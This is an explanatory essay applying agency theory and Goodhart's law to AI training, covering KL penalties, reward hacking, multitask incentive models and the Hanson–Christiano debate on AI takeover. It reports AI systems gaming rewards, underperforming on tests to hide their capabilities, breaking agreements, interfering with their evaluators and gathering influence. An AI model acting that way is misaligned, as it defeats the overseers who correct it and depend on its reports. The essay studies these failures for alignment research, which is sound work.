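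Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are thick-tailed. For example, with the power-law error above, suppose that a language model behaves as before 99% of the time and gives answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, while its KL divergence from its earlier behavior is only 0.17 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the gain is the same and the divergence drops to 0.003 nats. In both cases the average score on the goal hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. With a normal error, raising the average error by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

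Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where a system achieves an enormous proxy score but does no better on the goal than it did at the start. They prove that when errors are thin-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the KL penalty instead lets performance on the goal rise without limit. Some researchers have proposed penalising changes in the situations a system brings about, rather than in its individual actions. According to Kwa and colleagues, catastrophic Goodhart can still occur when the KL penalty is applied this way.

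The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues looked for thick tails in two open reward models and mostly found thin ones, although one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for very high-reward text. A language model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out thick tails.

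However, thin-tailed, independent errors should not produce the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are most likely not independent of the goal, perhaps because the answers that fool a reward model have features that people dislike. The reward models that Gao and colleagues used might also have had thicker tails than the open ones. Either way, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Kwa and colleagues took the name for their result from Goodhart's law, but their question came from the practice of penalising KL and their method from probability theory.

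### Adding more rewards

Among other remedies, Manheim recommended using several measures. Developers do something similar when they average several reward models, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models share some errors.

Their own research is about adding together rewards for different things. They trained language models on mathematics and programming with one reward for a correct answer and another for, say, a short one. In one example, the task was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while one trained on the sum of the two rewards replied "1" in 8 tokens.

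A simplified version of their model explains this. Suppose a serious attempt is correct 90% of the time but never short, while a quick guess is always short and never correct. The attempt earns 0.9 on average and the guess earns 1, so training favours the guess, even if the AI started out making serious attempts.

Giving brevity a weight below 0.9 would solve this case. But if a serious attempt at a problem succeeds only 10% of the time, the weight has to be below 0.1. This may partly explain why, in the experiments, a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another. Li and colleagues instead reward brevity only when the answer is correct, so a wrong guess earns nothing. With one mid-sized model, the share of problems solved within four attempts was 58% under this scheme and 22% when they added the rewards together. A second measure can therefore help, but a developer also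 has to decide which measure takes priority.

### Goodhart's own model

Goodhart returned to the subject with Christopher Hennessy, an economist at London Business School. Their paper, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), studies a statistician who fits a prediction model to historical data that no one had falsified, then applies it to people who know the formula and can pay to falsify their figures.

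Suppose a lender's formula adds 0.5 to an applicant's credit score for every £1,000 of savings. Let a be the amount by which an applicant overstates savings, in thousands of pounds, and suppose the effort and risk of doing so are equivalent to losing a²/8 points of score. Applicants overstate until the loss from one more pound of exaggeration equals the gain, which happens at a = 2. Every score therefore rises by 1, and the lender's predictions are too high by the same amount. In general, if the formula adds β per £1,000 and the loss is ½ca², each applicant overstates savings by β/c thousand pounds, which raises the prediction by β²/c.

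In this case everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so the lender can deduct 1 from every score and leave the slope unchanged. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, those with larger savings add more, and the lender has to reduce the slope instead. Hennessy and Goodhart give a general procedure for both cases. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how the people in the historical data would have falsified their figures if they had faced it, and then picks the formula that predicts best from those falsified figures.

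In both cases, the statistical regularity shifts by an amount that the lender can calculate, and the corrected predictions are as good as they were on honest data. The regularity does not collapse, which is striking because the model is by Goodhart, who said that it would tend to. His original wording suited central banks, which did not know how people would respond to a target, but a statistician who knows how they will respond can correct for it.

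The correction restores accuracy, but applicants still waste money on falsification. Each spends 0.5 on exaggerating, because anyone who stayed honest would lose 1 from the common deduction. Smaller slopes would reduce the waste. Ridge regression, a standard technique that limits the sum of the squared slopes to avoid fitting noise, reduces it as a side effect. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink the slopes less than would be best for society. Averaging two different formulas also helps. If one uses only savings and the other only income, with equal slopes and equal costs of falsification, the average halves what applicants spend on it.

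The applicant's choice follows the same rule as that of the teacher who inflates test scores, with the slope in place of the bonus rate. Yet Hennessy and Goodhart cite neither Holmström and Milgrom nor Baker. In economics, they build on the Lucas critique and more recent work on manipulated data. Their problem also differs from an employer's because the lender wants only to predict. Nothing an applicant does in response to the formula is useful, so a stronger incentive would not encourage any good effort.

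Their exact corrections require knowing what falsification costs. If it costs one applicant four times as much as another, the first inflates the score by 0.25 and the second by 1, so no single deduction is right for both. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which also starts from Goodhart's law, had earlier presented a model of manipulation that can be estimated from data and tried it in a real-world experiment.

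## Does the agency model fit AI systems?

The teacher in Holmström and Milgrom's model and the loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's are people who want money, dislike some kinds of effort and can refuse an offer. An AI system may do none of these things, so a theory of how to pay people needs checking before anyone applies it to AI.

### Which part of the system is the agent?

When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the training process is what responds to the reward. It adjusts the language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more common. If the usual KL penalty has weight m, the process in effect maximises

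(1/m) × average proxy score − KL.

This has the same form as the teacher's expected bonus minus her cost, αμ(t) − C(t). The incentive strength α is 1/m, and the KL penalty replaces the cost of effort. The penalty is zero for the original model's behaviour, just as the teacher's cost is lowest at the efforts she makes on a fixed wage.

The trained model could also be the agent. In the agency model, a bonus changes the teacher's behaviour but never her preferences, so if the school in the earlier example withdraws the bonus, she goes back to 0.67 units of drill and 0.67 of discussion. Training, however, changes what a language model tends to do. A model that learned to write long answers because they scored well will keep writing them after the scoring stops.

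A third candidate is the company that sells access to the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes research on contracts for sellers who charge by the token and could therefore profit by choosing a model that doesn't suit the customer. Such a company has costs, wants money and can turn customers away, so agency theory applies to it without adaptation, though the theory is harder to apply to the other two candidates.

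| Assumption | Training process | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Effort has a private cost | The developer chooses the penalty | No known dislike of work, but limited capacity |
| The agent dislikes risk | Normally not | Depends on what it has learned |
| A wage persuades the agent to take part | Not needed | Not needed at present |
| The principal knows the tasks and costs | In part | Much less |
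| The contract is enforceable | Yes, but it rewards the proxy | Doubtful |
| The agent takes the measuring system as given | Only if training never rewards tampering | Not if it can reach that system |

### Effort, risk and pay

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work but AI agents need not, because developers can in principle design reward functions that prevent shirking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay has no effect on an artificial agent because the agent has no interests of its own, which leaves human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do as ways to control it.

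Effort substitution can occur even when the agent doesn't dislike work. A willing writer still can't fit both a full proof and a full list of caveats into a 200-word answer. Wang and Huang therefore replace the cost of effort with a fixed computing budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) similarly compares limits on the outputs a model can produce with the cost interactions in multitask theory.

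The answer to how strong incentives should be does change. In the teacher example with θ = ½ and equally valuable tasks, the best bonus was 0.29, and it would be ½ if she didn't mind risk. Even the ½ allows for her cost of effort, which the school authority has to cover. Nobody bears the cost of a KL penalty, so a developer with the same functions would look only at the benefit. That keeps rising as α rises, so there would be no best value of α. If discussion were worth three times as much as drill, the benefit would fall with every increase in α until no discussion was left, and over that range the best α would be zero.

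The developer has a reason to choose a moderate α only if the benefit itself peaks at a moderate value. In the earlier example where drill and discussion are useless without each other, the benefit peaks at α = ¼, regardless of anyone's cost of effort. The model's account of which tasks compete is therefore the part that applies best to AI systems, while its bonus formula needs to be reworked.

Trained models can respond to a cost even when it is hypothetical. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let models either keep a sure reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee k to uncover a hazard that threatened a partner's decision. In one version, the partner followed a script and the model received a share of the team's gain. According to Holmström's theory of teams, the model should pay once its share exceeds 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3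 Ultra switched within 0.03 of this threshold on average.

Two other models, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, paid more than half the time at every fee and share. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it had calculated the payoffs correctly. But when its partner was another AI agent instead of a script, it uncovered the hazard in 56% of cases with no fee and only 6% with a fee of 0.15. Doubts about the partner might explain the change. Even so, a cost function estimated from its behavior with the scripted partner would have poorly predicted its behavior with the AI partner.

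The assumption that agents dislike risk is easier to drop. Training normally maximises an average score, which corresponds to r = 0, so the risk premium disappears. Distortion and the case for the builder's fixed wage both remain, but the secret coin toss that Ederer and colleagues studied no longer works, because it deters only agents who dislike risk.

An error that looks like noise in a sample of ordinary answers can become distortion under training, because a reward model's errors are usually repeatable. The teacher can't aim for luck in an exam. But if a reward model overrates answers that begin with a compliment, it will do so every time, and training can lead the AI system to begin more of its answers that way.

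An agent may also face less risk than its principal. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an assistant whose task ends when a dissatisfied user leaves, while the user still bears the consequences. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 30, but the assistant can lose at most 5. On average, the user loses 10 and the assistant gains 2.5. The assistant would therefore take a gamble that the user would refuse, even if it had no preference for risk.

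The wage matters least, because a developer doesn't need an AI system to accept a contract. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited. Suppose the right action is s, but an AI agent prefers s + b, and its payoff from action a is −(a − s − b)². Adding a reward of −2ba makes a = s its best choice. An employer would have to fund such a scheme for a human worker, while the developer's problem is that it doesn't know b.

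### Knowledge, contracts and measurement

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows neither what an AI agent wants nor everything it can do. In their model, a capable agent can also pass itself off as a less capable one by underperforming on tests. This undermines the check suggested earlier, in which the principal uses results under weak incentives to forecast results under stronger ones. If the agent deliberately underperforms under the weak incentives, the forecast could be wrong even if the principal analyses the results perfectly.

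A contract with a trained model is hard to enforce. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose owner knows the AI agent's objective but can't enforce how it uses the computing capacity it receives. In the experiments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents broke agreements when this was convenient. The usual threat against a human who breaks an agreement is a later penalty, but *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that users discard many AI agents after a single task. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* concludes that designers should measure how far an agent's behaviour responds to a contract instead of assuming that it does.

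The last assumption is that the agent takes the measuring system as given. Reports in 2026 of AI agents interfering with the systems that evaluated them give strong reason to doubt it. The assumption could also fail without interference. Wang and Huang argue that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, so the same evaluation system will cover less of what matters.

### Hanson's challenge

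In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who predict disaster from AI should explain why the economic literature on agents gives so little sign of it. He was responding to a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer complaints to the police, until people lose control over the direction of society. In the scenario, some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake.

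Hanson read this as a claim about agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what it wants, and agency rents, the extra an agent can earn because others can't see all that it knows and does. He thought it plausible that both grow in proportion to the work delegated. If a principal loses 20 out of 100 to such problems and the work doubles in value, it loses 40 out of 200 but keeps twice as much as before. Christiano's scenario seemed to require losses that grow faster than the gains.

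The literature lists many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noise, and agents who can coordinate, but Hanson pointed out that greater intelligence isn't among them. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, whom he called infinitely smart, and typically find modest losses. In his example, a twelve-year-old monarch needs help to run a kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers to choose from.

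But a perfectly rational agent in these models chooses the best action from a list that the principal also has. A more intelligent AI system might think of actions missing from the principal's list. Models that hold the list fixed can't show whether that makes delegation more dangerous.

### The reply from Carlier and Davidson

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made this point in 2020, after reviewing the literature and consulting economists. They found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They also called the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result. The multitask model is brittle in this way, since the best bonus in the teacher example ranged from −0.29 to 0.86 depending only on how the tasks interacted and how valuable discussion was.

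They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents, and he didn't think so. Ordinary rents could let AI systems build up influence, and most of the damage would come from what they did with it later. An employee who buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer has not earned an unusually high rent. Agency theory covers how much he earns but not what he does with it. (If AI systems receive no wages, Carlier and Davidson suggested, computing power could play the same role.)

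The multitask model is even less useful in a dispute about rents, because it contains none. The authority sets β so that the teacher gains nothing by taking the job. In the earlier example where a fixed wage was the best contract, poor measurement still reduced the surplus by 2 units out of 4.67, so losses can be large even without rents. In a related correction, Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" in their claim that imperfect monitoring gives agents rents, after the researcher Wei Dai questioned it.

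Hanson replied in the comments that thousands of critics say economic theory rests on unproven assumptions that affect its conclusions, and that the same complaint could be made about any theory in any field. His claim was about who had to make the argument, and he denied having said that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano.

His reply works better against the charge that the models are brittle than against the charge that they leave out intelligence. All models simplify, and a brittle one can still be useful if someone measures its inputs. But leaving out intelligence matters little in a study of sales commissions, where staff and managers are about equally clever, and a great deal when that study is used to judge an agent far cleverer than its principal.

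Carlier and Davidson doubted that models of a principal who overlooks an action would teach much, because the bad outcome follows almost directly from the assumption. Hanson had a stronger point here, answering that real principals overlook things all the time and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions. Neither side had a model that settled how much harm such oversights cause.

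### Is a reward function a contract?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had argued against Hanson that agency theory relies on enforceable contracts, which human institutions might be unable to impose on advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought this was a real limit in the most pessimistic scenarios, but not the main weakness in Hanson's argument. One commenter rejected Armstrong's objection, arguing that people would delegate to AI by setting its motivations, and that such a "contract" would enforce itself because the AI system would be motivated to keep it.

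Carlier and Davidson replied that the theory separates what motivates the agent, which belongs in its utility function, from enforcement, which is a background condition. The distinction matters because an employer takes the teacher's preferences as given and can choose only her pay. If the employer could also choose her preferences, it could make her want exactly what it wants and pay her a fixed wage.

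A developer has some of that power, but exercises it through a proxy. During training, the reward works like a perfectly enforced contract, because the computer applies it to every answer. The commenter was therefore right that enforcement isn't the problem in training, but perfect enforcement doesn't protect the developer from errors in the proxy. After training, only the habits the reward produced remain, and the developer has no guarantee that they match even the proxy.

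### Would Goodhart's law do better?

Manheim commented on the same discussion that work on Goodhart's law, which he admitted was his pet idea, more usefully captures much of the problem of powerful agents and missed consequences. One of Carlier and Davidson's examples, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, can be used to test this claim. People ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

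Suppose the machine can use a familiar treatment or the catalyst. Each unit of either one raises the proxy, ocean chemistry, by 1. A unit of the treatment adds 1 to the goal, while a unit of the catalyst subtracts 3. With the cost function from the section on distortion, the machine uses α units of each. Designers who know only about the treatment will set α = 1 and expect the goal to rise by 1, but it will fall by 2 because the machine also uses a unit of the catalyst. If they had included the catalyst in the same formula, they would not have rewarded ocean chemistry at all.

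The taxonomy's precaution of moving in small steps could help designers who lack the full list. In a trial at α = 0.1, they would expect the goal to rise by 0.1, but it would fall by 0.2. They would notice the fall if they measured oxygen, but the taxonomy doesn't identify oxygen as something to measure. The trial also wouldn't help if only a later, more capable machine could invent the catalyst.

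Manheim's claim therefore holds up fairly well for missed consequences. Later research on Goodhart's law has also produced forecasts, such as the curves of Gao and colleagues, though only where researchers had a stand-in for the goal. The claim is weaker for powerful agents. Adversarial Goodhart describes an agent that subverts its measure, but it doesn't specify costs or rewards, so it can't be used to predict when the agent would do so. Like agency theory, it also doesn't explain what an agent later does with the influence it has gained.

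### Can inspection supply what the model needs?

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that agency theory fits AI agents better than it fits people, because developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective, while people often depart from the rational behaviour that economists assume. They accept that a "contract" with an AI agent is ill-defined, and that having a model's parameters doesn't mean understanding them.

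Wang and Huang base their case on the reward model. An economist usually can't inspect an employer's performance measure, but a developer can compute how much a reward model's score changes when an answer becomes, say, more flattering. These changes show how much weight the reward model gives to different aspects of quality. The developer still has to ask experts or users how much each aspect is worth, and to estimate how strongly the AI follows the evaluation by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation.

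From these quantities Wang and Huang calculate an index for each aspect. They claim that an index above 1 means the AI will put too much effort into that aspect, but this is not always true. Suppose three aspects are equally valuable, the reward gives them weights of 2, 4 and 0, and the AI gives equal weight to the reward and the designer's aims. The indices are then 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. If there are 3 units of effort to divide and quality grows with the square root of effort, the designer wants 1 unit on each aspect. The AI puts in 0.77, 2.14 and 0.09, so the first aspect gets too little effort despite its index of 1.5. Under Wang and Huang's assumptions the index ranks the aspects correctly, but it isn't enough to determine which ones receive too much effort.

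Inspection also reveals more about the training process than about the trained model. Hadfield and Koh accept that AI systems are optimisers but argue that nobody can be sure what they are optimising, which is one reason they resist simply relabelling the people in existing economic models as AI. They cite a language model that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which also began suggesting that users with marital trouble hire an assassin. The training task had nothing to do with marriage, so a developer who had inspected only that task would have had no warning.

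## What AI research has grown out of the agency model?

Several lines of alignment research borrow from the economics of contracts. Some take only a few terms and an analogy, while Wang and Huang's 2026 paper uses the multitask model itself to prove results about reward hacking.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compared a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, or because no court could verify some of the terms. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook circumstances, engineering takes effort, and nobody yet knows how to teach a machine some of the things people value. Some gaps are deliberate, since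 a developer may plan to revise a reward later, just as two firms may plan to renegotiate.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the multitask result one paragraph. The lesson they draw for AI is that concentrating on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one, which Campbell's law also suggests. The agency model adds the less obvious advice to weaken a reward that is working or leave it out altogether, but they don't discuss when a developer should follow it.

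In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room, and a vase now stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, because her contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to predict what a community would condemn and to count it against their reward.

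Like the teacher's liking for discussion, these implied terms give an agent a reason to do unmeasured work, and a weak incentive can't protect that work without such a reason. Rewarding the robot less per box would not save the vase, because the robot would still have no reason to avoid it. A language model, by contrast, starts with habits learned from human writing, and the KL penalty keeps it close to them, so a weaker reward leaves more of those habits in place.

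### When the reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models incomplete rewards mathematically. A person values L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A robot's reward covers only J of these attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The robot keeps increasing this proxy reward for as long as it can.

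Suppose, for example, that a website's owner cares about revenue and users' well-being, each measured from some reference level. An amount s of either is worth 1 − e^(−s), so each further unit is worth less than the last. The two amounts can't add up to more than zero. The reward covers only revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
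| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

At first the robot makes the owner better off, because revenue is scarce and well-being is plentiful. Later it gives up increasingly valuable well-being for revenue that hardly matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions together guarantee losses of any size. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough. If each unit of revenue and well-being were always worth 1, the first condition would fail, and the robot's trades would leave the total at zero. If well-being could not fall below −1, the second condition would fail, and the owner would end up no worse off than at the start.

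The paper's own illustration doesn't fully meet these conditions. It describes a recommender system with four attributes, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100, so no attribute can fall below −10 and the loss is limited. Rewarding only two of the attributes leads to a total of about 14, compared with a best possible total of 20.

They propose two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the website example, this robot would be safe but useless, because revenue can rise only if well-being falls. Such a robot is also hard to build, because it must avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

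The second remedy is for the person to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources. The person rewards the J most sensitive attributes and checks the ranking again after a short time. In the website example, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 2.7 and well-being with 0.4, so the owner would reward revenue and switch the robot off when the two sensitivities were equal. This method guarantees improvement only if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

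Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not cite Holmström and Milgrom, but they draw on economics for the terms principal and agent, the idea of an incomplete contract, and Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B. The resource limit in their model plays the same role as effort substitution. The robot always optimises as far as it can, so the developer chooses when to stop it rather than how strong to make its incentives.

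In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use information theory to reach a similar conclusion. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes skill. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. A weak bonus similarly limits how far the teacher will go to earn it, but the paper derives its limit on capabilities without agency theory.

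### Which behaviour can a score produce?

People who know that a formula will be used to judge them can respond by improving or by gaming it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) examines which formulas encourage improvement. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, each of which raises one or more features that the evaluator can see.

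Suppose a student has one hour. Cramming raises the test mark by 1, copying raises the homework mark by 1, and real study raises both by 0.6. If only the test counts, the student crams. If both marks count equally, real study adds 1.2 in total while cramming or copying adds only 1, so the student studies. The evaluator gets the student to study by combining two measures, even though a student can game each of them.

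If study raised each mark by only 0.4, no weights would work. Half an hour of cramming and half an hour of copying would raise both marks by 0.5, so any formula that rewards higher marks would reward that more than an hour of study. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) summarises a general result from the same model, that if any such formula can induce a given division of effort, a linear one (a weighted sum of the marks) can too.

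Total effort is fixed in this model, so only the relative weights matter, not the size of the reward. The part of economics it keeps is working out the agent's best response to each formula. Later work relaxes some of the model's assumptions. In one extension, real improvement carries over to the next round but gaming does not, so an evaluator can induce a wider range of good behaviour. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers people who don't fully know the formula or how their actions affect the features.

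*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* applies this model to developers who send different prompts to several copies of a language model and combine the answers. The student's numbers show why this might help. Suppose a developer wants specialist references on two topics but can reward only how well a list covers each topic. Specialist papers count 1 towards their own topic, and general surveys count 0.6 towards both. A list split evenly between the two kinds of specialist paper scores 0.5 on each topic, while a list of surveys scores 0.6 on each, so a single model will never produce the split list, however the developer weights the topics. But the developer can reward one copy for only the first topic and another for only the second, get specialist papers from each, and join the lists.

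The paper calls this support expansion and proves that it is one of only three mechanisms by which combining answers can widen what a developer can obtain. Of the other two, one produces an output that no single copy could, and the other moves away from a limit that each copy had reached. The example resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to give different tasks to different workers. This approach doesn't help with a quality that no available reward can encourage, unless combining the outputs creates it.

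*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The developer chooses the reward, knowing that the language model will balance it against the KL penalty. A reward that matches the user's values is therefore not always best. In the paper's example, a model initially gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

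One paper proves that, if the reward has to lie between zero and some maximum, the best reward gives the maximum to every answer better than a certain threshold and zero to every worse one. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving. In tests with a smoothed version of this reward, GPT-4 judged the answers as good as or better than those from other methods in about two-thirds of comparisons.

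The school authority chooses α by the same sort of reasoning, although the researchers say they do not explicitly use tools from contract design. The threshold solves a different problem, however. It corrects for the model's starting habits, and its calculation assumes that the learned reward model accurately represents what the user wants. The calculation therefore omits any quality that the reward model leaves out. The maximum reward offers some protection by limiting how far the answers can move.

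### Wang and Huang's multitask model

Wang and Huang start from five axioms: quality has several aspects, the evaluation covers only some of them, training makes the AI system respond to the evaluation, effort is limited, and the number of aspects grows quickly as the system gains tools that interact.

The AI system divides a budget of effort among the aspects. Effort eᵢ on aspect i produces quality g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer gives this aspect a weight of wᵢ, and the reward gives it rᵢ, or nothing if the evaluation doesn't cover it. The system itself puts weight λ on the reward and 1 − λ on the designer's goal, so λ = 1 describes one that cares only about its evaluation. The distortion index compares the weight the system gives to an aspect with the weight the designer gives it:

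Dᵢ = [λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ] / wᵢ.

For an aspect outside the evaluation, the index is 1 − λ.

Proposition 1, that the system puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluation leaves out, is correct under these assumptions. Let p be the value to the designer of one more unit of effort when the designer divides the budget, and let p′ be its value to the AI system when the system divides it. The designer wants wᵢg′(eᵢ) = p for every aspect, where g′ is the quality gained from a little more effort. The system sets wᵢDᵢg′(eᵢ) = p′, so it puts too much effort into an aspect exactly when Dᵢ is greater than p′/p, and too little when Dᵢ is smaller. Since both divide the same budget, p′/p lies between the lowest and highest Dᵢ. The aspects outside the evaluation have the lowest Dᵢ, so they get too little effort.

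These assumptions force the aspects to compete. Wang and Huang accept that in practice improving one aspect may also improve another, since careful reasoning could make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. In their view, this would reduce the shortfall but not remove it unless the overlap was perfect.

That isn't always true. Suppose the evaluation covers accuracy but not coherence. Each unit of reasoning counts as one unit of effort towards accuracy and half a unit towards coherence, while each unit of polishing counts as one unit towards coherence only. With g = 2√e and equal goal weights, the designer wants all the effort to go into reasoning, which is where the system puts it. Coherence therefore loses nothing by being left out of the evaluation.

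If the answer should also be courteous, and reasoning doesn't help with that, rewarding accuracy can improve one unrewarded quality and worsen another. With a budget of 3, λ = ½ and a reward weight of 2 on accuracy, coherence rises from 2.1 to 2.4 while courtesy falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The teachers in the Indian trial faced a similar situation, since a reward for some subjects could help one unrewarded subject and harm another.

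### What the distortion index can and can't tell a developer

An index above 1 doesn't always mean too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's rule, as an earlier example showed. The cut-off is p′/p, which can be much higher than 1. Suppose three aspects each have a goal weight of 1, and the evaluation gives two of them reward weights of 1.1 and 10 but leaves out the third. Suppose also that λ is ½, the budget is 3 and g = 2√e. The designer then wants one unit of effort on each aspect.

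| Aspect | Reward weight | Index | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Second | 10 | 5.5 | 2.87 |
| Third | None | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The index for the first aspect is above 1, yet the system cuts its effort on that aspect by nine-tenths because the reward for the second is so much larger. A developer who followed the published rule would worry that the system would overdo the first aspect.

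For this form of g, the correct cut-off is the square root of the average squared index, with each aspect weighted by the square of its goal weight. Here it is 3.2, which correctly puts only the second aspect above the cut-off. To calculate it in other cases, the developer would need to know how quickly returns diminish.

The index also works less well as a ranking than it first appears. With equal goal weights, a higher index does mean more excess effort. But suppose the goal weights are 1, 3 and 1, the reward weights are 5, 14 and 0, λ is again ½ and the budget is 11. The first aspect has an index of 3 and the second an index of 2.8, yet the first gets 0.21 units too much and the second 0.75. A developer who wanted to know where the effort was going should look at the second aspect first. (For this g, the index still correctly ranks the proportional excess.)

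A single overall score is enough if it points the AI system in the right direction. Wang and Huang argue against relying on one, because it gives the system only one direction to follow and leaves the others uncontrolled. But if the score is ten times the designer's goal and λ = ½, every aspect has an index of 5.5, and the system divides its effort exactly as the designer wants. Under a fixed budget, it could not overdo everything at once anyway.

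Baker's angle already implied this, since a proxy that points in the same direction as the goal causes no distortion, whatever its scale. The number of separate scores doesn't determine whether there is distortion either, because the system in Wang and Huang's model adds all its rewards into one total before choosing. Separate scores could still help a developer find which aspect has gone wrong, but the hard part is building an overall score close to the goal.

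*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a distortion index that it credits to Wang and Huang but calculates differently. The developer lists the qualities that matter and labels each evaluation question with the qualities it tests. A quality that no question tests gets an index of 1, the highest possible, whereas Wang and Huang would give it 1 − λ, the lowest value in their scheme. The library's index uses neither the reward weights nor the goal weights. It is a reasonable checklist of what a set of tests leaves out, but it is not an estimate from the multitask model.

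### Do more tools mean more reward hacking?

In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as AI systems gain tools. Each new tool can interact with every existing one, so the number of interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They assume that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, so the share of interactions it covers tends towards zero.

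The first step follows from its assumptions, but it depends on how an analyst counts aspects of quality. Wang and Huang say that their results don't depend on the number of aspects, provided the evaluation misses some. That is true of Proposition 1, but Proposition 2 is about how fast the number grows. If an analyst counted one aspect for each tool, a budget that grew in proportion to the number of tools could keep up. And if users rely mostly on a few combinations of tools, a developer could cover most of what matters by testing a small share of the pairs.

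The second step, from less coverage to more harm, can fail even in their own model. In the table below, every pair of tools is an equally valuable aspect of quality, and the developer tests up to five pairs per tool. The reward weight on each tested pair is twice its goal weight, and g is again 2√e. The last two columns show the share of the best achievable value that the designer loses.

| Tools | Pairs | Share tested | Loss if λ = ½ | Loss if λ = 1 |
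|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 780 | 26% | 13% | 49% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10% | 11% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1% | 2% | 90% |

When the system puts all its weight on its evaluation, the loss grows as Wang and Huang predict. If it puts half on the goal instead, the loss rises and then almost disappears. With 1,000 tools, the tested pairs are so few that the system spends little of its effort on them and divides the rest as the designer would like.

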